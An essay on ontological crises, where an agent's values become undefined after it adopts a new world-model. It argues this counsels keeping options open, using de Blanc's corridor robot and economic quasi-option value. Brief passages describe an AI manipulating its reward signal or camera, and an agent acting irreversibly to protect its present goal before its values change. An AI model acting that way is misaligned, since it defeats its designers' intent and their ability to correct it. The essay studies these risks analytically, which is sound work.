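# Ontological crises as a reason to avoid irreversible optimization

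## How a change of world-model can leave values undefined, and why that might counsel delay

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new world-model over which its old utility function is not well defined. A world-model is the representation an agent uses to predict the world and the results of its actions. Its ontology is the kinds of things, states and properties it contains, such as coins, carpets and owners in one model, or particles and fields in another. A utility function assigns a number to each state in the model, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Researchers on artificial intelligence have treated the crisis mainly as the problem of designing an agent that keeps pursuing the same thing after it learns better physics. But an agent whose values may stop making sense in their present form also seems to have a reason to avoid making outcomes permanent while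 it still relies on those values.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, gave the problem its plainest illustration in 2012. A robot has the job of collecting spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model contains everyday objects as basic items, which move by roughly high-school physics, plus a rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. All goes well until a prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function accepts only a list of everyday objects with properties such as shape and colour, the new model supplies only particles, and the software halts with an error. The coins are still under the sofa. (The prankster is there for convenience. A robot that learned the physics for itself could end up in the same place.)

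The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. De Blanc considers an agent whose programmers understand its first ontology, $O_0$, and write by hand a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns a number to each state of that model. The agent then comes to believe that a different ontology, $O_1$, describes its surroundings better. Its beliefs are now about states of $O_1$, but its utility function covers only states of $O_0$, so it cannot make plans until it connects the two. De Blanc sketches a way to connect them with a probabilistic map from states of $O_1$ to states of $O_0$.

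*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the term "ontological crisis" more narrowly, for cases where a better model no longer contains the objects an agent values. De Blanc's wider sense is more useful, because a goal can also fail when the new model still contains everything it mentions.

### Three ways for a goal to fail

In the simplest failure, the thing a goal refers to turns out not to exist. Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI that aims to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven, and then discovers that there are no souls. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) allows for the same outcome in a proposed agent design. The designer describes the things that matter, and the agent looks for them in its learned model. If nothing fits the description, the agent fails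 or keeps searching.

An object in the old world-model can also have several candidate counterparts in the new one. Newtonian physicists spoke of mass, but relativity distinguishes proper mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the Newtonian term partially referred to both, as Michael Devitt recounts in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998). An agent with the goal of maximizing mass would have to choose between them, and it could not settle the choice by measurement.

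*Ontology identification*, an article about specifying goals for AI systems, shows why choosing how to carry a goal over to a new world-model is a question of value. In its example, an agent wants as much diamond as possible and thinks of carbon atoms as indivisible. After learning about protons and neutrons, it encounters carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Its original goal doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts that make up a human mind. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts also decides whether chimpanzees count, even if they don't mean to.

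A change of world-model can also leave the valued objects intact but make their total value undefined. Suppose someone wants the world to contain as much good, on balance, as possible. *Infinite Ethics* points out that if the world already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, no finite act changes either amount, because adding a finite quantity to an infinite one leaves it the same size. Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that, on current physics, the universe is probably infinite, in which case standard theories that add up value cannot compare any of the outcomes a real agent has to choose between.

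*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu's 2016 master's thesis in philosophy, instead sorts many of the cases by how the new model relates to the old. Sometimes a law links the two vocabularies, as with heat and the motion of molecules, and translation is fairly easy. Sometimes one higher-level kind has many physical realizations, as pain does in people and chimpanzees, and sometimes there is no straightforward link at all. Pärnpuu treats "warrantless goals", such as locating one's sister when one has no sister, as a special case. His scheme is more useful for repairing a goal, since it tracks how hard the repair will be. A division into missing objects, split objects and uncomputable totals locates the fault in the goal itself, and also covers infinite worlds, which Pärnpuu's scheme has no category for.

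### Neighbouring problems

An ontological crisis is easy to confuse with ordinary uncertainty about facts. Before the prank, the coin robot may not know whether there is a coin under the sofa. It can cope, because for each action $a$ it can compute an expected utility,

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the states in its model, $P$ is the probability of each state given the action, and every term exists. After the prank the probabilities are fine, and quite possibly better than before. What is missing is $U(s)$. More looking under sofas improves $P$ and does nothing for $U$.

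De Blanc also distinguishes uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, though he allows that one might want to erase the distinction. A programmer could list many ontologies and translate the utility function into each before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function and ordinary uncertainty over models, but both would cover only the models somebody had thought of. An agent that has not conceived of a possibility, a state called unawareness, assigns it neither a probability nor a utility.

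Uncertainty between known moral theories is also a different problem. Someone torn between maximizing total welfare and never breaking a promise has to weigh two theories, each of which gives a clear answer about whether to break this promise today. The coin robot has only one theory, which it has never doubted, and gets no answer from it. The two problems can overlap, though. Once physicists have distinguished proper mass from relativistic mass, the mass-maximizer has two well-defined goals to weigh, which looks a lot like moral uncertainty.

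A change in taste alone leaves the old preferences intelligible. A woman who loved opera at thirty and cannot stand it at fifty can still say which evening out her younger self would have chosen. Tegmark observes that people do not always keep their childhood goals, and much of that is probably due to changes in taste. But a child who behaves well to please Father Christmas loses the object of that goal on learning that he does not exist. We can distinguish the two kinds of change by checking whether the old utility function would still rank the options.

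### Actions that no later action can undo

None of this would matter much for present choices if agents could repair every mistake afterwards. An irreversible action removes options that no later action can restore without an unacceptable sacrifice. Someone who spends an ordinary coin can earn another. Someone who melts down a rare coin can commission a replica, but whether that restores the loss depends on whether the owner valued metal in a certain shape or that particular object with its history. A felled plantation grows back in decades, an old forest takes centuries, and nobody can at present bring back most extinct species. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees, depending on how much an agent can recover, how long the recovery takes and what the agent must give up for it. In the strictest sense every action is irreversible, because nobody can recover the time it took, so a rule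 against irreversible action in that sense would forbid everything, including waiting.

Lock-in, the extreme case, fixes an outcome, a goal or an institution for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. Such systems could preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, far into the future, and could run institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Even if this is possible, it may not happen. But if the paper is right, a civilization could lock in, for longer than its species has existed, values that it had stated in the ontology of a single century.

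### The argument for keeping options open

The case against making outcomes permanent now can be put in five premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent states its values in terms of a particular world-model.
2. The agent may replace that world-model with a better one.
3. Over the new world-model, the old values may give no clear verdict about what to do.
4. Some actions are irreversible.
5. The agent has reason now to care about the verdict it would reach later, once it had worked out what its values come to in the new world-model.
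6. Therefore actions that leave options open have an extra value now, on top of whatever value the old utility function assigns to their results.

This argument adds some weight in favor of reversible actions (economists call a closely related quantity quasi-option value), but it doesn't establish how much, and it doesn't rule out any action.

The argument has to be assembled from several sources. De Blanc describes how values depend on a model and fail when the model changes, but he does not discuss irreversible actions. Forethought supplies an extreme case of irreversibility. Tegmark comes closer to the full argument. He begins with goals that a better world-model reveals to be undefined, and he ends by warning against ceding control to a superintelligence before people have answered the questions on which those goals depend. However, handing over control is the only irreversible step he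 considers, and he does not argue that an open option has a value of its own. Some writers on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, urge discovery before optimization and safeguards against lock-in. That is close to the conclusion above, but they reach it mostly because they fear that present values are mistaken, which is a different problem from values that give no direction because they are undefined.

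Most of the premises are disputed. One of them, that values depend on a world-model, is false of some agents. AIXI, an idealized learner with unlimited computing power, tries only to maximize its reward signal, which it receives whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

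A subtler objection is that people who talk about coins and persons have been talking about the real world all along. The world, acting through the senses, produces someone's everyday map, and the map produces a judgement of value. Together, these two steps give a rule that goes from the world, however physicists describe it, to a judgement, so the old values are hard to work out but never undefined. This may well be right for familiar cases, but it helps less where the senses can go wrong (an AI that wanted its webcam to show diamonds could be satisfied with photographs of diamonds) or where nobody can say what map an unprecedented situation would produce.

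The prospect of a new world-model is harder to deny. *Ontology identification* notes that humans have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A designer could still build an agent that cannot change its ontology. The article's example is a diamond-maximizer that can only consider hypotheses about classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it might conclude that the real universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous atomic computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, so it would avoid the crisis but care about a world that almost certainly does not exist.

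It is unclear how often a change of world-model leaves old values undefined. People who learn that apples consist of atoms go on eating apples. Dai's explanation is that they never really replace their everyday model. They keep it and use physics for particular purposes, which works until they encounter something the everyday model cannot describe. Pärnpuu reproduces a typology by Stuart Armstrong in which the most dangerous crisis leaves an agent with its old utility function plus a lot of noise, because that change is difficult to detect. The agent still reaches a clear verdict, but the verdict is wrong and nothing prompts the agent to wait. If Armstrong is right, the agent needs to be cautious before the crisis, while it still knows what it meant by its values.

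People disagree about whether an agent's later verdict on its old values has authority, though hardly anyone disputes that some actions are irreversible. Tegmark's paper contains material for both sides. He asks whether anyone would accept an intelligence-boosting brain implant knowing that it would make them want to kill their loved ones. Most people would refuse, so a successor's opinion does not bind its predecessor just because the successor is cleverer. Tegmark also doubts that goals survive self-understanding. Humans know that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes, yet they use contraceptives. A later self might be just as indifferent to the old goal, and its verdict would then not be an interpretation of the old values. Dai raises the bleaker possibility that no principled translation of the old values exists, in which case there is no later verdict to wait for.

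Besides the five premises, the conclusion requires that the agent expect to learn enough before its options expire, and waiting can itself close options off. The value of keeping an option open is also normally calculated using a single utility function, which here is in doubt. Counting options instead does not solve this problem, because which options an agent regards as preserved depends on its current ontology, as the melted coin and its replica show. An agent that could carry its old utility function over to the new model, even roughly, could at least estimate an option's value.

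## A robot in a corridor: translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc tried to translate a utility function to a new model using a procedure that a computer could run, and he tested it on a robot in a corridor. The example is useful mainly because it is small enough for a reader to check nearly every number by hand. With one small change, it also gives a case where the robot would have done better to wait, and a similar case where waiting would have gained it nothing.

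### Matching two models by what they predict

De Blanc works only with finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the resulting state. Both the transition and the observation can be random. A model with $n$ states has an $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$ of transition probabilities for each available action $x$, and a single matrix $A$ that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column is a probability distribution. For instance, column 3 of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action $x$ in state 3.

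This setup is still common. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to the field for mathematicians, also builds a world-model from hidden states and a transition rule, and notes that the world may not follow it. For example, a pizza drone with a mislabelled map has a definite world-model that doesn't match the streets.

Suppose, then, that a robot has a utility function $U$ over an old model $O_0$ and comes to prefer a new model $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model back to the states of the old one. That direction may seem the wrong way round, but the robot will want to know how good a new state is, and only old states have utilities. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability of old state $i$ given new state $j$, the new utility of $j$ is an average:

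$$(U\circ\phi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

All the difficulty lies in choosing $\phi$. De Blanc wants it to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, $\phi$ should simply pair up the duplicates, and if they are nearly identical it should nearly do so. To get this he adds a second map in the opposite direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ even though it need not be a true inverse, and he asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the roles exchanged, and the models should also agree about what the robot will see. (Computer scientists call the exact version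 of this relationship a bisimulation.)

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is the average extra surprise of someone who expects outcomes in the proportions $q$ when they really come in the proportions $p$. The divergence is zero if the two agree and infinite if $q$ rules out something that can happen. De Blanc treats each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated versions as approximations, sums the divergences of the columns, and looks for the two maps that make the total as small as possible:

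$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_{x} D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The published formula has an extra factor in both observation terms, which leaves matrices that cannot be multiplied together. The version here follows his description in words.)

A reader in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum thread about the paper, asks why it uses this measure rather than another. The reader also worries that the divergence is not symmetrical, since $D(p\,\|\,q)$ usually differs from $D(q\,\|\,p)$. The asymmetry seems fairly harmless here, because de Blanc adds the divergences in both directions, so swapping the two models, along with the two maps, leaves the total unchanged. But the paper gives no reason for preferring this measure, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc.

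De Blanc's program finds the maps by hill-climbing. It starts from random numbers, makes small changes, and keeps the ones that improve the total. This kind of search can get stuck at a point that is better than all nearby points but not the best overall. The program found several such points, and de Blanc reports the best result of ten runs. An agent that used this procedure could end up with a goal that depended partly on its random starting numbers.

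### Four cells become five

The robot believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays put. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two inner cells look alike. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which gives the four cells utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then the robot discovers the corridor has five cells.

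De Blanc's best map, $\phi$, has a row for each old cell and a column for each new one:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one. New cell 2 corresponds to old cell 2, since each is one step from the left end, and new cell 4 corresponds to old cell 3, since each is one step from the right end. The middle cell, new cell 3, is two steps from both ends. The old corridor had no such cell, and $\phi$ divides new cell 3 almost equally between old cells 2 and 3.

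The even split keeps the divergence finite. Suppose the ends still correspond to the ends, but $\phi$ sends the middle cell entirely to old cell 3. In the old corridor, a step right from cell 3 leads to the right end, so the translated prediction for a step right from the middle cell is the right end, with certainty. But the robot arrives in new cell 4, which has a predicted probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 2 fails in the same way for a step left. Splitting it between the two avoids both failures, but the predictions are mediocre. For a step left from the middle cell, the published maps give the true result a probability of only about 0.35.

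None of this affects the robot's goal. Composing $U$ with $\phi$ selects the bottom row of the matrix, so the five cells get utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the goal is still to stand at the right end. The middle cell is still ambiguous, but both of its possible counterparts had a utility of 0.

De Blanc does not try a goal that can be partly achieved, but the same map works well for one. If the robot had wanted to be as far to the right as possible, with utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new utilities would be 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4. The middle cell's utility is about halfway between its neighbours', which is where most people would put it.

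De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. That is fair for the old corridor, where each inner cell returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. The claim is too strong for the new corridor, whose middle cell has no counterpart in the old model. That cell returns to itself only 28% of the time and ends up as each of its two neighbours about 36% of the time, so the round trip loses most of the information about it.

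### A goal that the new corridor divides

The published example is an easy case for the method, because everyone can see what the robot ought to do. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes the literature more generally because, in the usual examples, it is moderately obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis.

Translation is harder if the robot's goal is to stand in old cell 3, a case that is not in de Blanc's paper. The old utilities are then 0, 0, 1 and 0. In a four-cell corridor, cell 3 is both third from the left and next to the right end, but in a five-cell corridor no cell is both.

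| Goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, translated by $\phi$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old cell 3, translated by $\phi$ | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 3, read as "third from the left" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3, read as "next to the right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that before the discovery the robot started at the left end, moved right twice and bolted itself to the floor. According to its old model, it had scored 1, the best possible result. It is now stuck in the middle of a five-cell corridor, where the translated utility function gives it 0.496. A robot that had waited could walk to new cell 4 and score 1, about twice as much.

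With the original goal, the bolts would not have lowered the robot's score. A robot that walked until it saw the right end and bolted itself down there scores 1 both before and after the discovery. The change of model and $\phi$ are the same in both cases. So a coming ontological crisis is a reason to wait only if the translation is ambiguous and the possible counterparts differ in value.

Nobody has settled which feature of old cell 3 made it worth standing in. The robot can't find out by looking harder, because it already knows exactly where it is and how long the corridor is. The figure of 0.496 should therefore not be read as the probability that the middle cell really is old cell 3. If the owner wanted the robot next to a power socket and had counted cells from the left, the middle cell is worth 1 and new cell 4 is worth nothing. The bolted robot is then in the right place, unlike a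 robot that waited, trusted $\phi$ and walked to cell 4.

The map favours cell 4 because de Blanc's criterion compares the two models one step at a time, so being one step from a visible end counts for more than being two steps from the other end. This is a reasonable way to match states for prediction, but it has no connection with power sockets. Waiting therefore helps this robot only if it spends the time finding out what the goal was for, most simply by asking. If it waits only to run the translation, it will get a definite answer that may still be wrong.

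A simple test could also have prevented this loss. If the robot had taken one more step to the right before getting out the bolts, its old model would have predicted a view of the right end. The robot would have seen neither end, and known that something was wrong with its map while it could still walk back. An agent may be able to avoid this sort of loss without a theory of ontological crises, just by testing its model in some reversible way before doing something irreversible.

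The robot could have found a sign beforehand that its goal was fragile, even though it had only one of the two models needed to calculate $\phi$. It could have noticed that its sensor does not distinguish cell 3 from cell 2 but does distinguish the right end. The goal of standing in cell 3 depended on how the robot divided up the corridor, and a goal like that is more vulnerable when the division changes.

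### How far the method reaches

De Blanc says his paper is only a start on the subject, and he lists many things it leaves undone. The method assumes that the robot keeps the same sensors and motors, and that both models divide time into steps of the same length. It does not cover continuous models. It is also far too slow for large models. The corridor example needs two maps with 40 entries in total. A model that tracks just twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a single map between two such models has about a trillion entries.

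Another limitation bears more directly on when to wait. Every column of $\phi$ adds up to 1, so every new state has to correspond to something in the old model. If the thing the agent valued turned out not to exist, the procedure would still return a complete utility function, and nothing in that function would indicate that it was meaningless. The agent could become suspicious if the leftover divergence were large, but de Blanc does not suggest a threshold above which it should give up.

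A deeper objection is that no measure of fit could be the right one. *The obliqueness thesis*, an essay on how values relate to intelligence, calls solutions like de Blanc's unsatisfying, and the discussion that follows the essay gives a reason. Ideally, a new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. (The mathematical term is a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure.) New theories in physics have not been like that, so the old ontology has to be warped to fit. One could define a measure of warping and minimize it, but the choice of measure looks more like a preference than something rationality could settle. In the power socket example, someone who cares about distance from the left wall has reason to reject de Blanc's measure, and cannot be argued out of it with information theory.

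Wei Dai wrote in reply to the essay that failing to find a satisfactory solution is very weak evidence that none exists. He is surely right, given how few people have looked. Work on natural latents, hidden variables that quite different models might have to share, is one attempt to find a translation that does not depend on an arbitrary measure. A commenter in the forum thread on de Blanc's paper called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. That may be true of a general solution, but without a specific algorithm it would have been much harder to see that the same crisis leaves one goal intact and splits another.

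### Which agents have ontological crises

De Blanc's robot has an ontological crisis because its goal is defined in terms of hidden states, and its model of what those states are then changes. Not every agent has a goal defined this way.

AIXI, the idealized reward-maximizer, avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its own percepts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why its goal can't concern anything else. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of those programs may contain an atomically detailed model of the world, but nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Only the program's output has a known meaning, because it has to match the stream of bits from AIXI's webcam. So a designer can make AIXI maximize some function of its inputs but can't give it a goal about its surroundings.

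A corridor robot with a percept-based goal might aim to receive the "right end" signal. That goal would still make sense if the robot discovered more cells, but the robot could also achieve it by sticking a picture of the right end over its camera. De Blanc objects to percept-based goals for this reason, though he grants that humans and other animals rely partly on this kind of reinforcement.

A commenter on the Arbital article argues that an agent can use percepts to learn what a word such as "programmer" refers to, without having to want certain percepts. It could then relearn the word under a new physics by whatever process it used the first time. On this view, the diamond-maximizer is a misleading example, because its simplicity tempts people to write down a model by hand and say what diamond is within it. That is a good criticism of de Blanc's setup, which assumes a hand-written utility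 function, but I don't think it removes the ambiguity.

A robot that learned its goal from examples in a four-cell corridor would face the same problem when the fifth cell appeared. "Third from the left" and "next to the right end" describe the same cell in a four-cell corridor, so the examples would not show which description to follow in the longer one.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents whose reward depends on things they cannot perceive, which is closer to what de Blanc wanted. The kind of reward function it considers avoids his translation problem, but the agent cannot learn to do well without certain assumptions about that function.

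An agent can also avoid an ontological crisis by never changing its ontology. A commenter on Armstrong's typology of crises argued that an agent would never change its ontology if its designers specified both its prior (its initial probabilities for all the hypotheses it can entertain) and its utility function over a single ontology. Such an agent cannot abandon that ontology because it has no hypotheses outside it. It will either grow more and more confused or find a way to describe its observations in the old terms. In both cases the utility function still applies, but it may no longer mean what the designers intended.

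A robot that could only model the corridor as four cells would keep finding that crossing it took one more move than expected. It might conclude that the floor was slippery and that its wheels sometimes spun. Its goal of standing in cell 3 would still be well defined, but it would refer to a place in a corridor that doesn't exist. The diamond-maximizer that believes only in classical atoms is in the same position. According to Arbital, nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it gave zero probability to universes made of quarks or simply did not care what happened in them.

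If the commenter is right, de Blanc's crisis affects only agents that can replace the whole space of hypotheses used to define their goals, a narrower class than his paper suggests. But an agent with a fixed ontology is hardly safer with irreversible actions, because it never reaches a point where its values give no answer and so never has that reason to hesitate. Any caution has to come from its designers, who can see that the floor is not slippery.

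Agents that do change their ontology may have crises often. A realistic agent would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms when doing chemistry, and would revise these descriptions whenever it found more efficient ones. According to Arbital, an agent will probably discover how best to represent diamonds well before it discovers what they are made of. On that view, routine changes to the agent's representations would cause problems long before new physics does.

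*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, a 2016 essay by William Gillis, goes further and argues that any agent capable of radical science must be open to changes in its values. Gillis observes that people survive changes of worldview remarkably well, and he thinks this is because a person doesn't have a single, uniform utility function. Someone who learns something disturbing thinks about it in the morning and again in the evening, tired and rested, partly through the imagined eyes of other people. Some of these perspectives cope better than others, and they gradually merge, leaving the person with slightly different values. If an agent can only survive such a crisis this way, Gillis argues, then an AI with a rigid goal, such as making paperclips, could not do the science that would make it dangerous, and any AI able to do that science would first drift away from such a goal.

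The argument depends mostly on the "if". De Blanc's robot is a modest counterexample, since it replaces its model and keeps its original goal exactly. AIXI is a stronger one, at least on paper, because it can adopt any computable theory of its inputs without changing what it maximizes. Gillis could fairly reply that the robot's environment is only a corridor, that AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and that people are the only agents known to have done radical science. His account may well describe how human values change, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of minds handling the transition differently.

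Even as an account of people, Gillis's account complicates the case for waiting. The robot that waited for a better map kept its goal and could use the map to achieve it, but a person who waits in Gillis's way will have slightly different values by the time they decide. An agent that foresaw such a change would have some incentive to protect its present goal, perhaps by doing something irreversible before that goal changed.

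## A dam in a canyon: what it is worth to keep options open

The robot that bolted itself to the floor lost about half its score because it could no longer move when it got a better map. Economists can estimate that kind of loss before it happens, using a method they worked out during a long American dispute about a dam.

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. In the 1960s power companies wanted to dam it, and the Federal Power Commission, which licensed US hydroelectric projects, had to decide whether to let them. (Harvard Kennedy School's *High Mountain Sheep Dam* (1975) is a teaching case about the decision.) The Commission granted a licence in 1964. Three years later the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission, because it had compared rival dams without properly asking whether the public interest called for any dam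 at all. In 1975 Congress made the canyon a national recreation area and banned further dams there.

John Krutilla, a natural resource economist, wrote about the canyon more than once. In *Hells Canyon Case*, an early study of a project there, he and Eckstein described the project's services as mostly marketable and thought that conventional cost-benefit methods could value the rest. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (1972), Krutilla and Cicchetti treated the wild canyon itself as a resource with benefits of its own. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) is about whether to keep it for wilderness recreation or develop it. The projects differed, but the list of things a stretch of river could be good for had also grown. A planner who had flooded the canyon based on the earlier list could not have restored it when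 the list grew.

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* builds on Krutilla's conclusion that the best amount of natural environment to keep will probably grow over time. If development can't be reversed, this is a reason for restraint even without any uncertainty. Suppose a planner knows that people will want the wild canyon more each decade, while other sources of power get cheaper. A dam that is worth having this year may be one the planner would like to undo in twenty years. Since that won't be possible, it may be better not to build it.

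Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher added uncertainty in 1974. They considered a decision-maker who does not dislike risk and who will learn more about the value of the wilderness before getting a second chance to develop it. Even this decision-maker should count something against developing now, because development removes the chance to use that information. They called this amount quasi-option value. (Economists already used "option value" for something they associated with aversion to risk.) Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages, and treats those averages as certain, will choose the irreversible option too often.

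Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping an option open that comes from being able to learn before using it. It equals the value of waiting when the later decision can be made after learning, minus the value of waiting when that decision must be made today.

### A worked example

Let the value of leaving the canyon alone be zero. A dam yields 12 if the planner builds it now and 10 if the planner builds it later, since a later dam produces power for fewer years. With probability $p$, the canyon will prove to have a value of 40 that nobody can see yet, and a dam would destroy it. Building now is therefore worth $12-40p$. A planner who waits will build only if the canyon turns out to be ordinary, so waiting is worth $10(1-p)$. Waiting is better when

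$$10(1-p) > 12-40p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{15}.$$

At $p=0.1$ the choices look like this:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 8 |
| Wait, but commit today to building later | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 9 |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, which is 3. Delay costs 2, so waiting comes out ahead by 1.

The quasi-option value is $30p$ for any $p$ up to a quarter, because learning lets the planner avoid a net loss of 30 whenever the canyon is valuable. Above a quarter, a planner who could not learn would leave the canyon alone. Learning is then useful because it might show that the canyon is ordinary and allow a dam worth 10, so the quasi-option value is $10(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises. The value peaks at 7.5, when an uninformed planner would be indifferent between building later and not building. A planner who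 is nearly certain either way gains little by keeping the option open.

So far I have assumed that the planner always learns whether the canyon is valuable. Suppose instead that the research will identify a valuable canyon only some of the time, and that the planner builds whenever it finds nothing. At $p=0.1$, waiting beats building now only if the research has more than a two-in-three chance of identifying a valuable canyon. Otherwise the planner bears the loss from the delay and still floods a valuable canyon too often for waiting to be worthwhile. The robot in the corridor was in this position if it waited only to run de Blanc's translation procedure.

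Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that a dam will bring an extra 40, but only if the planner builds it early, perhaps because it would save a town from a flood. The value of building now rises from 8 to 12, while waiting is still worth 9, so the planner should build. Any chance above 1 in 40 would justify building now. If the hidden value of the canyon and the benefit of an early dam are equally likely, they cancel out, and building now is worth 12 whatever the probability, while waiting is never worth more than 10.

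Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to wait. Waiting makes sense only if acting would close off more than waiting would, after allowing for how likely and how valuable the lost options are. The general argument for keeping options open depends on the same condition. It is easy to overlook what waiting closes off, because a flooded canyon is more visible than a benefit that never arrived. A civilization that could settle other galaxies might lose an enormous amount of value by delaying.

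### Flexibility without a settled goal

The planner in the example is uncertain about the canyon but knows exactly how to score it, whereas an agent that expects an ontological crisis also doubts its scoring. A theory David Kreps published in 1979 helps here because it does not assume that an agent's preferences will stay the same.

Kreps considered choices between menus. Someone who books a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak, even though she will order just one dish. If she already had a fixed ranking of the dishes, the longer menu would be worth no more to her than its best item. Kreps proved that if a person's preferences over menus meet two conditions, she chooses as if she were adding up the best item on the menu for each of several possible future selves. The conditions are that a longer menu is never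 worse, and that dishes which add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a longer one. The value of a menu $M$ is then

$$V(M)=\sum_s \max_{x\in M} u_s(x),$$

where each $u_s$ is a utility function that she might turn out to have.

In the corridor, the robot's goal of standing in old cell 3 had two readings, "third from the left" and "next to the right end". We can treat each reading as a possible future utility function. A robot that can still move will score 1 on whichever reading it adopts, for a total of 2 across both readings. A robot that has bolted itself to the middle cell scores 1 on the first reading and 0 on the second, for a total of 1. So the robot has a reason to stay mobile even if it doesn't yet know which reading is right and has no single utility function that covers the new corridor.

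In the formula, doubling a future self's probability has the same effect on the choice of menus as doubling its utilities. We therefore can't infer how likely each future self is from someone's preference for long menus, only the product of probability and utility. An agent with two rival interpretations of its goal still needs some way to compare what is at stake under each.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the theory in 2001, partly to deal with unforeseen contingencies. By letting menus include lotteries over dishes, they made the set of possible future preferences essentially unique, so an observer could in principle work it out from someone's choices. The theory applies to a diner who wants the longer menu even if she can't list what might change her mind.

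This is close to what an agent facing an ontological crisis needs, but it assumes that the agent knows what the options are. The diner may not know why she will want fish, but she knows what fish is and whether the restaurant serves it. A new ontology can change the list of items, as with the melted coin, and a theory that starts from a list of menus does not help the agent foresee that.

### What past surprises can justify

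People cannot assign a probability to a possibility they have never thought of, but they can notice that unforeseen possibilities have turned up before. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have tried to build a theory of caution on that observation.

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) count a player as believing something if it is true in every course of play the player considers possible. But the player's model contains only possibilities the player is aware of, and "there is something I haven't thought of" is not true in any of them. By this definition, no player can believe that statement, however often it has been true.

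Grant and Quiggin's solution is to add induction. A proposition has inductive support if it has been true in the past and the player has never found it to be false. Everyone has discovered something they had missed, so everyone has grounds to expect that it will happen again. People can also see that others overlook things, and they have no good reason to think they are exceptions. Someone whose ontology has changed before can therefore expect it to change again, even if they can't describe the next one.

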